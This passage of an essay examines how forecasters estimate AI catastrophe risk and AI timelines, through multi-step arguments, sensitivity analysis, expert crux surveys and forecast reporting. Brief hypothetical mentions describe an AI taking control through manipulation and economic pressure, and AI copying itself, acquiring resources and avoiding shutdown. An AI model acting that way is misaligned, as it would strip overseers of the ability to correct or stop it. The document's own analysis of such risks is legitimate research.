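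In the economist's model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk from uncontrolled AI, though a higher risk of other disasters offset some of that reduction. The size of the reduction depends on some strong assumptions. He assumed that researchers would solve alignment in a single step and that they lacked time, when they might instead lack money or expertise.

In Carlsmith's list, safety is the default, since a catastrophe happens only if all six steps do. Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought catastrophe was the default and that several things would have to go right to prevent it. If six things must go right and each has a probability of 61%, the risk of catastrophe is 95%, whereas six steps towards catastrophe with the same probabilities give a risk of 5%. A forecaster who thinks each step is slightly more likely than not can therefore reach either figure,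 depending on whether the steps lead to safety or to catastrophe.

Other researchers rebuilt Carlsmith's argument as an interactive model in the software package Analytica, so users could enter their own credences. Participants in a workshop on the model thought his version leaned towards optimism, but that simply reversing it would lean as far towards pessimism. They recommended balancing the two. With equal weights, the figures in the last paragraph average 50%, and almost all the uncertainty is then about which list is correct.

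The workshop also found places where the steps do not match the ways a catastrophe might unfold. An AI might take control through manipulation and economic pressure without first doing a trillion dollars of damage. And even if safe systems are much harder to build, careful developers may have built some by the time a careless one releases a dangerous system. The fourth and fifth credences therefore have to cover both worlds where safe AI helps with defence and worlds without safe AI. The single number for each step is an average over these cases, and that average depends on which cases remain after the previous step.

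### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

A long list of steps can also produce a very low probability for the arrival of AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, at human cost or less, and be in wide use. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges' own estimates ranged from roughly 10% to 45%.

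| Step by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
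| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities in the table is 0.4%. The first five multiply to 1.1% and the last five to 38%. The geometric mean of the ten is 58%, and it would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, the judges' lowest estimate.

The lowest probability depends heavily on one uncertain number, how many operations the brain performs per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 10^20 to 10^21, whereas Cotra's forecast used about 10^15. At 10^17 operations per dollar, the price from the earlier training-run example, an hour of computing at the middle of their range costs about $11 million. At Cotra's figure it costs $36, which is already close to the limit Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set. They allowed for AI that needs far less computing power than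 the brain, which is partly why they gave the step 16% and not something near zero. But even if the step were certain, the overall probability would be only 2.5%.

They acknowledged the objection that any method which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". A long list can mislead if it overlooks other routes to the same result, or if its later probabilities are not conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. They replied that their steps were general enough to cover many routes. They had also adjusted for earlier success. For example, they assumed that chip factories and power stations would be built much faster than they would otherwise expect. Assuming earlier success also raised their estimates of the danger from war and regulation, because a country may lash out if its rival invents such a technology.

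That answers the charge of carelessness, but the adjustments are still guesses. In a world with the algorithms, fast learning and cheap computing, people would have an enormous incentive to build robots and chip factories, and AI workers to help design them. If those two steps are each 90% likely instead of 60% and 46%, the result is 1.2%. Raising the cost step to 50% as well brings it to 3.7%. A few moderate corrections that share a cause can therefore raise the paper's estimate ninefold, although no single one refutes it.

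Events since 2023 mostly concern the software steps. Time horizons and scores on the Remote Labor Index have grown quickly, but even if both software steps were certain, the overall probability would rise only to 1.7%. This progress provides little evidence about robots, wars or the cost of running a system that can do every job, so it cannot by itself refute an estimate that depends on those steps.

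The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave answers that imply a much higher chance of AGI, about 20% by 2039. Its definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows higher costs. But dropping the robot step from the table raises the product only to 0.7%, so the definitions explain only part of the gap. The rest comes from the probabilities forecasters assign and whether they multiply steps at all.

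### The floor under a very small probability

Multiplying the probabilities of enough steps can produce a risk of one in a million or less. The chance that the list of steps is wrong then matters more than the probability of any step on it. Under the model-error formula from Ord and colleagues, a 1% chance that a model of AI catastrophe is wrong, with a 5% risk of catastrophe in that case, adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall risk. The overall risk therefore cannot be lower than 0.05%, however small the model's own estimate is.

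This makes no visible difference to Carlsmith's 5% and raises a calculated 1.6% only to 1.63%, but it turns one in a million into about one in 2,000. So a reviewer who multiplies six small credences and reports a one-in-a-million risk is also claiming, perhaps without noticing, to be almost certain that the six steps cover every route to catastrophe.

A 1% chance of error is low by the standards of published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from two leading journals, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues suggest checking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly and whether the calculation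 is correct. In Carlsmith's argument, the calculation is the smallest concern, since anybody can check a product of six numbers. The model is more doubtful, given the disputes over order and direction. If it had a 20% chance of being wrong in a way that left a 10% risk, the total risk would be at least 2%.

The ten-step estimate is just as sensitive to the chance that its framework is wrong. A reader who puts that chance at 10%, and who would in that case give transformative AI by 2043 a 25% probability, gets an overall probability of 2.9%, about seven times the calculated 0.4%.

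A second argument for the same conclusion can lower the floor if it is independent of the first. If two such arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000, and a 5% risk in that case adds only 0.0005 percentage points. Several estimates based on Carlsmith's six steps are not independent in this way, because they all omit any route to catastrophe that his list omits.

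## How to find the variables that dominate a forecast

It is easy to see how each input affects a product of six numbers, but in a simulation with dozens of inputs, even the person who wrote the equations may not know which ones most affect the result. Analysts have several methods for finding out, which differ in how many model runs they need and what they can miss.

### Changing one input at a time

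The simplest method starts from a best guess for every input. The analyst runs the model with one input at the low end of its range, then at the high end, and returns it to the best guess before testing the next. A tornado chart shows the results as horizontal bars, one for each input, with the longest at the top. In such a chart of Kokotajlo's uplift estimates, the longest bar would be for the present uplift, with the wait for an Automated Coder ranging from 13 to 44 months. The bar for the doubling ratio would run only from 18 to 25 months.

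This takes two runs for each input and one for the best guesses, or 17 runs for a model with eight inputs. But a different starting point can change all the bars completely.

Suppose an event happens only if two independent conditions, A and B, both hold, and each has a probability of one half. For example, A might be that a company deploys a dangerous system, and B that its safeguards fail. If the analyst starts with neither condition holding, switching on either one alone does nothing, so neither seems to matter. If the analyst starts with both holding, switching off either one prevents the event, so both seem decisive. If only A holds at the start, B seems decisive and A irrelevant.

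### Dividing up the variance

Analysts can avoid choosing a starting point by averaging over all the values the inputs might take. The usual way is to calculate Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs.

Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, Y has an average of 1/4 and a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The first-order index of A is the share of this variance that a forecaster would expect to remove by learning A alone:

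first-order index of A = Var(E[Y | A]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | A] is the probability of the event once A is known. It is 1/2 if A holds and 0 if not, and the variance of those two equally likely values is 1/16. The index is therefore one third. B also accounts for a third of the variance by itself, and the remaining third is their interaction, the part that depends on the combination of the two.

The total index of A includes its interactions. It is the share of the variance that would be left, on average, if the forecaster knew everything except A:

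total index of A = E[Var(Y | all inputs except A)] / Var(Y)

If B holds, the event depends entirely on A, and the variance left is 1/4. If B doesn't hold, the event is impossible, and the variance left is 0. The average is 1/8, which is two thirds of 3/16. The two total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

The same calculation gives very different results for other rules, even when each condition still has a probability of one half.

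| The event happens if | First-order index of each condition | Total index of each condition | Variance due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| both of two conditions hold | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| all of six conditions hold | 1.6% | 51% | 90% |
| exactly one of two conditions holds | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In an argument with six steps, like Carlsmith's, learning about any one step may remove very little uncertainty even though every step is necessary. An analyst can safely ignore an input if its total index is close to zero, but a near-zero first-order index alone is not enough.

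Sobol indices require many more runs than a tornado chart. A standard procedure for k inputs runs the model N × (k + 2) times, where N is often 1,000 or more. With N = 1,000, eight inputs require 10,000 runs and 33 inputs require 35,000. The method also assumes that the inputs are independent, because there is no single correct way to divide the variance that correlated inputs share. It can't be used on the date of an event if the event never happens in some runs, because the date then has no finite variance. The analyst can instead ask whether the event has happened by a given year, but the ranking of the inputs may then depend on the year.

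### Sorting the simulations by outcome

An analyst who has saved the inputs and results of a Monte Carlo simulation can look for the variables that dominate the forecast without running the model again. The analyst separates the runs in which the event happened from those in which it didn't, and compares their inputs. In the two-condition example, A holds in every run with the event and in a third of the runs without it. The health economist who surveyed readers about AI risk used this method when he compared the answers behind his low-risk and high-risk worlds.

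Sorting works badly for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.1%, only about ten of 10,000 runs will contain it, too few for a reliable comparison. Sorting can also miss interactions. Suppose one country gains a decisive lead only if exactly one of two rivals makes a breakthrough. Each rival makes a breakthrough in half of the runs with a decisive lead and half of the runs without one, so neither seems to matter. Comparing pairs of inputs would reveal the pattern, but 33 inputs form 528 pairs, and some will look important by chance.

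### What it is worth to learn an input

Even when an input dominates a forecast, investigating it helps a decision-maker only if the findings could change their choice.

Suppose the two-condition event would cause $100 million of damage, and a $30 million precaution would prevent it. With a 25% chance of the event, the expected damage is $25 million, so the precaution is not worth buying. If the decision-maker can first learn whether A holds, they will buy the precaution only if it does, because the chance of the event is then 50% and the expected damage is $50 million. Their average cost falls from $25 million to $15 million, so learning whether A holds is worth up to $10 million.

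Now suppose the precaution costs $60 million. Even if A holds, the expected damage is only $50 million, so the decision-maker still won't buy it. Learning only A or only B is therefore worth nothing. But someone who learned both would buy the precaution only when the event was certain, which would cut the average loss from $25 million to $15 million. Learning both is worth the difference, $10 million.

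To use this method, an analyst needs to know the available actions, their costs, and whether anyone can learn the input's value before the decision. Variance and sorting don't require this information, so they are easier to use but less helpful for deciding where to spend a research budget.

### METR's eight-parameter model

Kwa's model for METR is small enough to check by hand why some inputs matter more than others. It has two main equations:

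growth in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

The first is a version of Jones's equation, where S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power and L is human labour. AI has automated a share f of research tasks, so people divide their time among the remaining 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and computing power, and β measures how quickly software gets harder to improve. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponent v determines how fast automation rises as effective compute grows, and Kwa calls 1/v automation slowness.

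| Input | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Automation slowness, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour share, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of improving software, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
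| Computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa fixed one input at a time, drew the others at random from their ranges, and recorded the median year in which AI would automate 99% of research. His results, unlike those in a tornado chart, do not depend on a single set of baseline values. Slowness and β moved the date most, and the other inputs had modest effects.

Slowness matters so much because it multiplies the number of orders of magnitude by which effective compute must still grow. Going from 50% automation to 99% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), where 1/v is the slowness. That factor is about 1,000 if slowness is 1.5 and about 240 million if it is 4.2. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), this would take 2.7 years with a slowness of 1.5 and 7.5 years with a slowness of 4.2.

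β also has a large effect. For software to keep growing at the same percentage rate while it becomes 1,000 times as efficient, research effort has to rise eightfold if β is 0.3 and 1,000-fold if β is 1.

The labour share matters little, even though automation affects progress only through labour. Kwa attributes this to fast growth in both labour and computing power. For example, suppose that in three years automation rises from 40% to 80% while human labour grows eightfold. The labour available for each remaining task then grows 24-fold, and computing power grows about 18-fold. If α + ζ is 0.9, research output grows 13.7-fold with a labour share of 0.12 and 14.6-fold with a share of 0.35.

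Few combinations of inputs push the median past 2036. Kwa found that slowness alone would have to exceed 3.6 to move the median into 2036, and that a β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034. He concluded that a later date would require both to be high. If the triangular distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, about 10% of draws have a slowness above 3.6, and only about one in 250 also has a β above 0.9. Kwa argued from this and similar models that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

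### Why a ranking holds only within one model

That conclusion depends on which inputs Kwa allowed to vary. He gave the growth of software efficiency a single value, although he named the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties about the date. An input with only one value cannot add to the spread of the results, however uncertain it is. Anson Ho's range for the growth of software efficiency runs from twofold to 50-fold a year. With slowness at the middle of its range and growth at a constant rate, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 7.9 years at the low end of Ho's range and 2.7 years at the high end. That effect is about as large as the effect of slowness.

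The two inputs are probably related. If software has been improving faster than Kwa assumed, then the automation achieved so far took more improvement than he thought, so slowness must be higher too. The two corrections would partly cancel out. Kwa's simulation omits this connection because it draws the inputs independently.

Changing the assumption about one input can also change how much another matters. If computing power did not grow in the example about labour, research output would rise 1.4-fold with a labour share of 0.12 and 2.7-fold with a share of 0.35, so the share would matter a great deal. A similar share can therefore determine whether progress accelerates in Forethought's model, which holds computing power fixed, but hardly affect the date in Kwa's.

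Some choices never appear in a ranking because they are part of the equations. To be conservative, Kwa's model assumes that AI never automates all the research and that AI work on one task cannot make up for a lack of human work on another. The model also has no doubling ratio, so an analyst who studied only that model would not learn how much the ratio matters in the 33-parameter AI Futures Model. Comparing the two models is the only way to test such choices, since AI did little research before 2025 and Kwa therefore doubts that anyone can test his against the past.

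### Asking people what would change their minds

Researchers cannot rerun a person's judgement thousands of times with different inputs, so they have to ask people how they would respond to new evidence. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were concerned specialists. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic initially gave a 0.1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%.

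After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

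The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their estimates. For each one, they gave the probability of a yes and their estimate of the risk if the answer was yes. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the value of information, which in this case measures a change in belief and not a saving of money. As a share of the most a person could possibly learn, it is

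1 − [c × H(u₁) + (1 − c) × H(u₀)] / H(u)

where c is the probability of a yes, u is the person's present estimate of the risk, and u₁ and u₀ are the estimates after a yes and a no. H(u) = −u log u − (1 − u) log(1 − u) measures uncertainty, and is zero when u is 0 or 1 and highest when u is 50%. The formula works like a first-order index, but with H in place of variance.

For example, a concerned participant might put the risk at 25% and see a 20% chance of a development that would lower that estimate to about 6%. If the development does not happen, their estimate rises to about 30%. Learning the answer would remove about 5% of their uncertainty. The best question for each concerned participant typically removed about that much, and the best question for each sceptic removed about 10%. The best question varied from person to person, and no single question removed nearly as much uncertainty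 for a whole group.

Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant to find out which questions would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The best question was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, the gap between their estimates would widen from 22.7 percentage points to about 30 if the answer was yes, and narrow to about 19 if it was no. Both people thought a no more likely, so the expected gap was about 21.5 points, only about 5% smaller than before. Most of that reduction came from the concerned participant, who would worry less if the answer was no.

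The sceptics' low estimates limit how far they can expect any question to move them on average. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates, so someone at 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The median sceptic would have gone up to 1% if METR had found those abilities, but gave only a 1% chance that METR would find them.

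Concerned participants said that a solution to alignment that experts accepted in principle would cut their median estimate from 25% to 2%, but it would not change the median sceptic's. Whether the American economy would grow faster, a popular topic in discussions of AI, was uninformative for the median person in either group. The most informative question for each group was whether people its members trusted would change their minds. The answer may predict a participant's future opinion, but it doesn't identify the evidence that would change it.

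### Building better questions

In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts could come up with more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events in which each branch changes the probability of a final outcome, here human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Interviewees first estimated that probability, then named events that would greatly change it and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually for dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070.

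The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers chose 13 for a longer survey, based partly on those responses. They compared the results with popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Even so, the best interview question, on whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 without an effective response, removed only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best question from the sites.

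With so few respondents, one strong opinion could put a question near the top of the list, and every question gave at least one respondent little or no information. The quick screening was also unreliable for experts, who gave their second-highest rating among the 2030 questions to one that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the screening results. The researchers may therefore have discarded other good questions.

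One of the highest-rated questions was whether by 2030 AI systems would be preventing many people from voting, moving freely or using their money. A yes would multiply the superforecasters' average estimate by about 13, from 0.25% to roughly 3%, and the experts' by about 1.9, from 16.8% to roughly 32%. The disagreement would shrink as a ratio, because the experts' estimate would be ten times the superforecasters' instead of 67 times, but it would grow in percentage points, from about 17 to 29.

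Both projects mostly valued questions one at a time, which can badly understate what several answers would reveal together. In the two-condition example, learning both conditions removes three times as much variance as learning either one alone. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants how they would respond to several surprises at once, so the 5% is not a limit on how far evidence could close the gap by 2030. McCaslin and colleagues asked about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, but only the sceptical superforecasters took part, so the results cannot show how the gap between the groups would change.

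### Whether a few variables drive the dispute

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the causes of disagreement about AI without questioning anyone directly. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, they used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. They called a disagreement a root if it didn't depend on any of the others.

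| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions made up the rest. Speakers talked about present facts more than anything else but disagreed about them much less often than their share of the premises would suggest. Values were not a major source of disagreement either, even though the method also looked for unstated premises.

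For some pairs of experts, one variable explains much of their disagreement. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the danger is manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Koçak and colleagues found seven disagreements between their arguments. Four of them followed from a disagreement over a single forecast, whether AI's abilities will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two root disagreements were over whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable and whether past success with countermeasures is relevant to a danger that allows no second chance.

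Across all the speakers, however, the arguments were more varied. Koçak and colleagues counted 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones. The pessimists' leading mechanism, a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for people, appeared in only 14 of their arguments. These counts measure how often people use an argument, not how much their estimates depend on it. A speaker might mention five mechanisms but rely on one, and only conditional forecasts like the Forecasting Research Institute's could reveal that.

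Those forecasts suggest that timing is one of the dominant variables. Both groups in the 2023 project gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas of thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population or well-being, the median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

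The wider range of outcomes could also explain some of that agreement. Both groups also estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, a less extreme outcome than extinction but with the same deadline. The medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, so broadening the definition of catastrophe without extending the deadline left a large gap. The longer period is therefore the more likely reason for the agreement, although this question and the longer-term one did not cover the same outcomes.

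Rosenberg and colleagues identified three other important differences: how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Together with timing, that makes four variables, which supports the idea that a few inputs drive the dispute. None of the four is likely to be settled by 2030, which helps explain why the near-term questions did so poorly.

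The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. Concerned participants trusted such arguments more, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. This difference can affect a person's answers about all four variables at once. A list of cruxes can leave it out, even if it matters more than anything on the list, because it is more like the choice of equations in a model than the value of an input.

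## How forecasters should report a forecast that hangs on a few variables

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster estimates the chance that an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2029. She thinks the answer depends mostly on whether coding uplift keeps growing at about its recent pace. If it does, she puts the chance at 70%, and if growth slows a lot, at 10%. She gives fast growth a weight of 40% and slow growth a weight of 60%, so her overall forecast is

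0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 34%

If the forecaster publishes only her 34% estimate, that is enough for a reader who has to bet on the event today, but not for one who wants to follow the question for the next three years.

A forecaster might give an event a 70% chance if uplift grows fast and a 10% chance if it grows slowly, and think fast growth is 40% likely. The overall forecast is then 34%. If new data is 2.25 times as likely under fast growth as under slow growth, the odds on fast growth rise from 2:3 to 3:2, or 60%, and the overall forecast rises to 46%. Readers need both conditional forecasts and the probability of fast growth to work this out. The 34% alone isn't enough, because another forecaster might give 34% however fast uplift grows, and the same data should leave that forecast unchanged. Readers also need the conditional forecasts to apply their own probability of fast growth. For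 example, someone who accepts those forecasts but thinks fast growth is 80% likely should arrive at 58%.

### A worked report

The full report can still be short. All the entries here are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | By 31 December 2029, a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools, in the judgement of a named panel |
| Overall forecast | 34% |
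| Other dates | 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2032, 90% by 2060 |
| Deciding variable | Time in which the amount of uplift above 1 doubles |
| Value at which the answer flips | About 8.5 months |
| Fast growth | Weight 40%, chance of the event 70% |
| Slow growth | Weight 60%, chance of the event 10% |
| Model output | 40%, with equal weights on fast and slow growth |
| Condition | Nobody deliberately slows AI development by more than three months (80% likely; if somebody does, the event has a 5% chance) |
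| Change since the last report | Up from 30%, because new surveys raised the weight on fast growth from a third to 40% |

The flip value comes from the simple uplift formula. If uplift is now 2 and an Automated Coder needs 20, the amount above 1 has to double 4.2 times in 36 months, or once every 8.5 months. But the forecaster is unsure of the other inputs. If uplift is now only 1.2, that amount would have to double every 5.5 months, and if uplift is already 4, every 13.5 months would be enough. She therefore gives the event less than 100% under fast growth and more than zero under slow growth.

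When forecasters publish a flip value, readers know which measurement to watch. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. Their examples are AI that completes several-week software projects on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They also want forecasts for different policies, since a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether any action would change that chance.

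### Modes, medians and model runs

The AI Futures Project publishes most of the items in the table, but journalists have still misunderstood its dates. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, the year its forecasters thought most likely. A mode can come well before a median. If an event has a 15% chance of happening in 2027, and 12%, 10%, 8% and 7% in the next four years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2031, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

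After the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers compared the project's old mode with its new medians, or with the new model's output. In the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the forecasters corrected these comparisons but admitted that they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. Their medians for AGI did move later, Daniel Kokotajlo's from 2028 to December 2030 and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the project assumes, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years. Measuring from the old mode of 2027 instead makes the change look a year longer.

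The project also distinguishes the median of a Monte Carlo simulation from the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a milestone requires both better software and new data centres, each with a median date of 2030, and the two dates are independent. With median values, the model gives 2030 for the milestone, but the chance that both are ready by then is 25%.

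Some newspapers attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the website had stated that it came from Lifland's parameters. The project later made Kokotajlo's parameters the default, so a hurried reader now sees the better-known forecaster's numbers. That reader can still mistake the model's output for his overall view.

### Judgement and conditions

In December 2025 the project published its forecasters' overall views separately from the model's output. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was later than the model's, but his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Nobody can check adjustments like these against data, but a reader who trusts the model more can undo them.

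The write-up of *AI 2027* included a curve fitted to benchmark results, which implied that AI would reach the top of the benchmark between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal found that the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead of that curve. The 80% range given by Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had informed his estimate, and agreed to correct the write-up.

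Until August 2026 the project was also unclear about whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary notes implied that they did, but some forecasters assumed that they didn't. The project then decided that all its forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. This makes its later forecasts easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with the earlier ones.

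A reader who wants to know what will actually happen still needs the chance of a slowdown. In the worked report, that chance is 20%, and the forecast without the condition is

0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 5% = 28%

### Explaining a revision

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier and listed both its new evidence (METR's revised tasks and the results of three new models) and the forecasters' new estimates of the doubling time and the required time horizon. This is much more useful than a new date alone, though the project did not estimate how much each reason contributed.

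Such a breakdown takes some care, because the size of each part can depend on the order in which the forecaster applies the changes. Suppose the forecaster in the example raises the weight on fast growth from 40% to 60% because of new data, and also corrects an error in her model, which raises the chance under slow growth from 10% to 20%. Her forecast rises from 34% to 50%. If she applies the new data first, the data account for 12 percentage points of the rise and the correction for 4. If she applies the correction first, the data account for 10 points and the correction for 6. She can publish both versions, which each show that most of the change came from evidence about the world.

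Forecasters should record their reasons when they change a forecast. Lifland's median for AGI moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. When he compiled this history for the AI Futures Project two years later, he had forgotten exactly why he made these two changes, which total about 15 years, and could only suggest likely causes. Kokotajlo's history has a different problem, because it combines forecasts of different events. In November 2020 he was forecasting a "point of no return", and in November 2023 the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, so some of the movement in his median may come from changes in the question.

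### Likelihood, confidence and the case against weights

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for the probability of a result and the quality of the evidence. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and "unlikely" means at most 33%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree.

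AI forecasters need both kinds of information, because a 34% chance could come from a thousand similar cases or from guesses about two regimes. On the IPCC's scales, the forecast in the example would be "about as likely as not", with low confidence. But the words are a poor substitute for the number, because the forecast could rise from 34% to 46% without changing its label, while a fall of two points would make the event "unlikely".

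The economist Charles Manski has long criticised incredible certitude, his term for exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. One form he describes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) is "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions based on different assumptions. Two AI forecasters who publish 70% and 10% because each takes a different regime for granted would be an example. Manski blames incentives, since other scientists reward strong findings and the public rewards simple answers.

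Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, argues against combining climate models into one forecast, and his objection also applies to the 34%. Researchers often give every model equal weight. Manski sees no compelling reason to do so, and he cites an IPCC report that found no generally reliable way to choose better weights. A forecaster who has only intuition to support weights of 40% and 60% has a similar problem.

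When nobody can defend a set of weights, Manski suggests choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret. An action's regret in a given regime is how much worse it does than the best action for that regime. Suppose the event would cost a company $100 million and a $36 million precaution would prevent the loss.

| Action | Expected cost under fast growth | Expected cost under slow growth | Maximum regret |
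|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the precaution | $36 million | $36 million | $26 million |
| Do nothing | $70 million | $10 million | $34 million |

By Manski's rule, the company should buy the precaution. But with the forecaster's weights, doing nothing has an expected cost of $34 million, so the company should not buy it.

The rule only partly avoids the problem of weights. With two actions and two regimes, it always leads to the same choice as equal weights, even if the company has strong evidence for slow growth. The choice also depends on which regimes are listed, because adding one far-fetched regime can change the maximum regret. But Manski's objection is a good reason to publish the forecast for each regime separately from the weights, so that readers who distrust the weights can ignore them.

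### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters may worry that readers will trust them less if they publish all this. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 participants, that tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust. Participants read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true number could be higher or lower.

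Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the vague sentence reduced that trust by 0.21. The researchers also showed readers different versions of a live *BBC News* article and questioned 1,531 of them. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who saw no range.

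Those figures described the present, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also tested a forecast. In their first study, 10,519 people in 12 countries read a figure for how many older COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Adding a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence reduced it by 0.26. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, some participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the following week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source, whether the number was a forecast or a current estimate, but a vague sentence again reduced trust in the number.

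Other results are more mixed. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States. Combining a margin of error with a plain-language description of the uncertainty made health information seem less trustworthy in Norway but had no significant effect in the United States. A review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, finds mostly neutral or positive effects, but notes that people may respond better to narrow ranges than wide ones.

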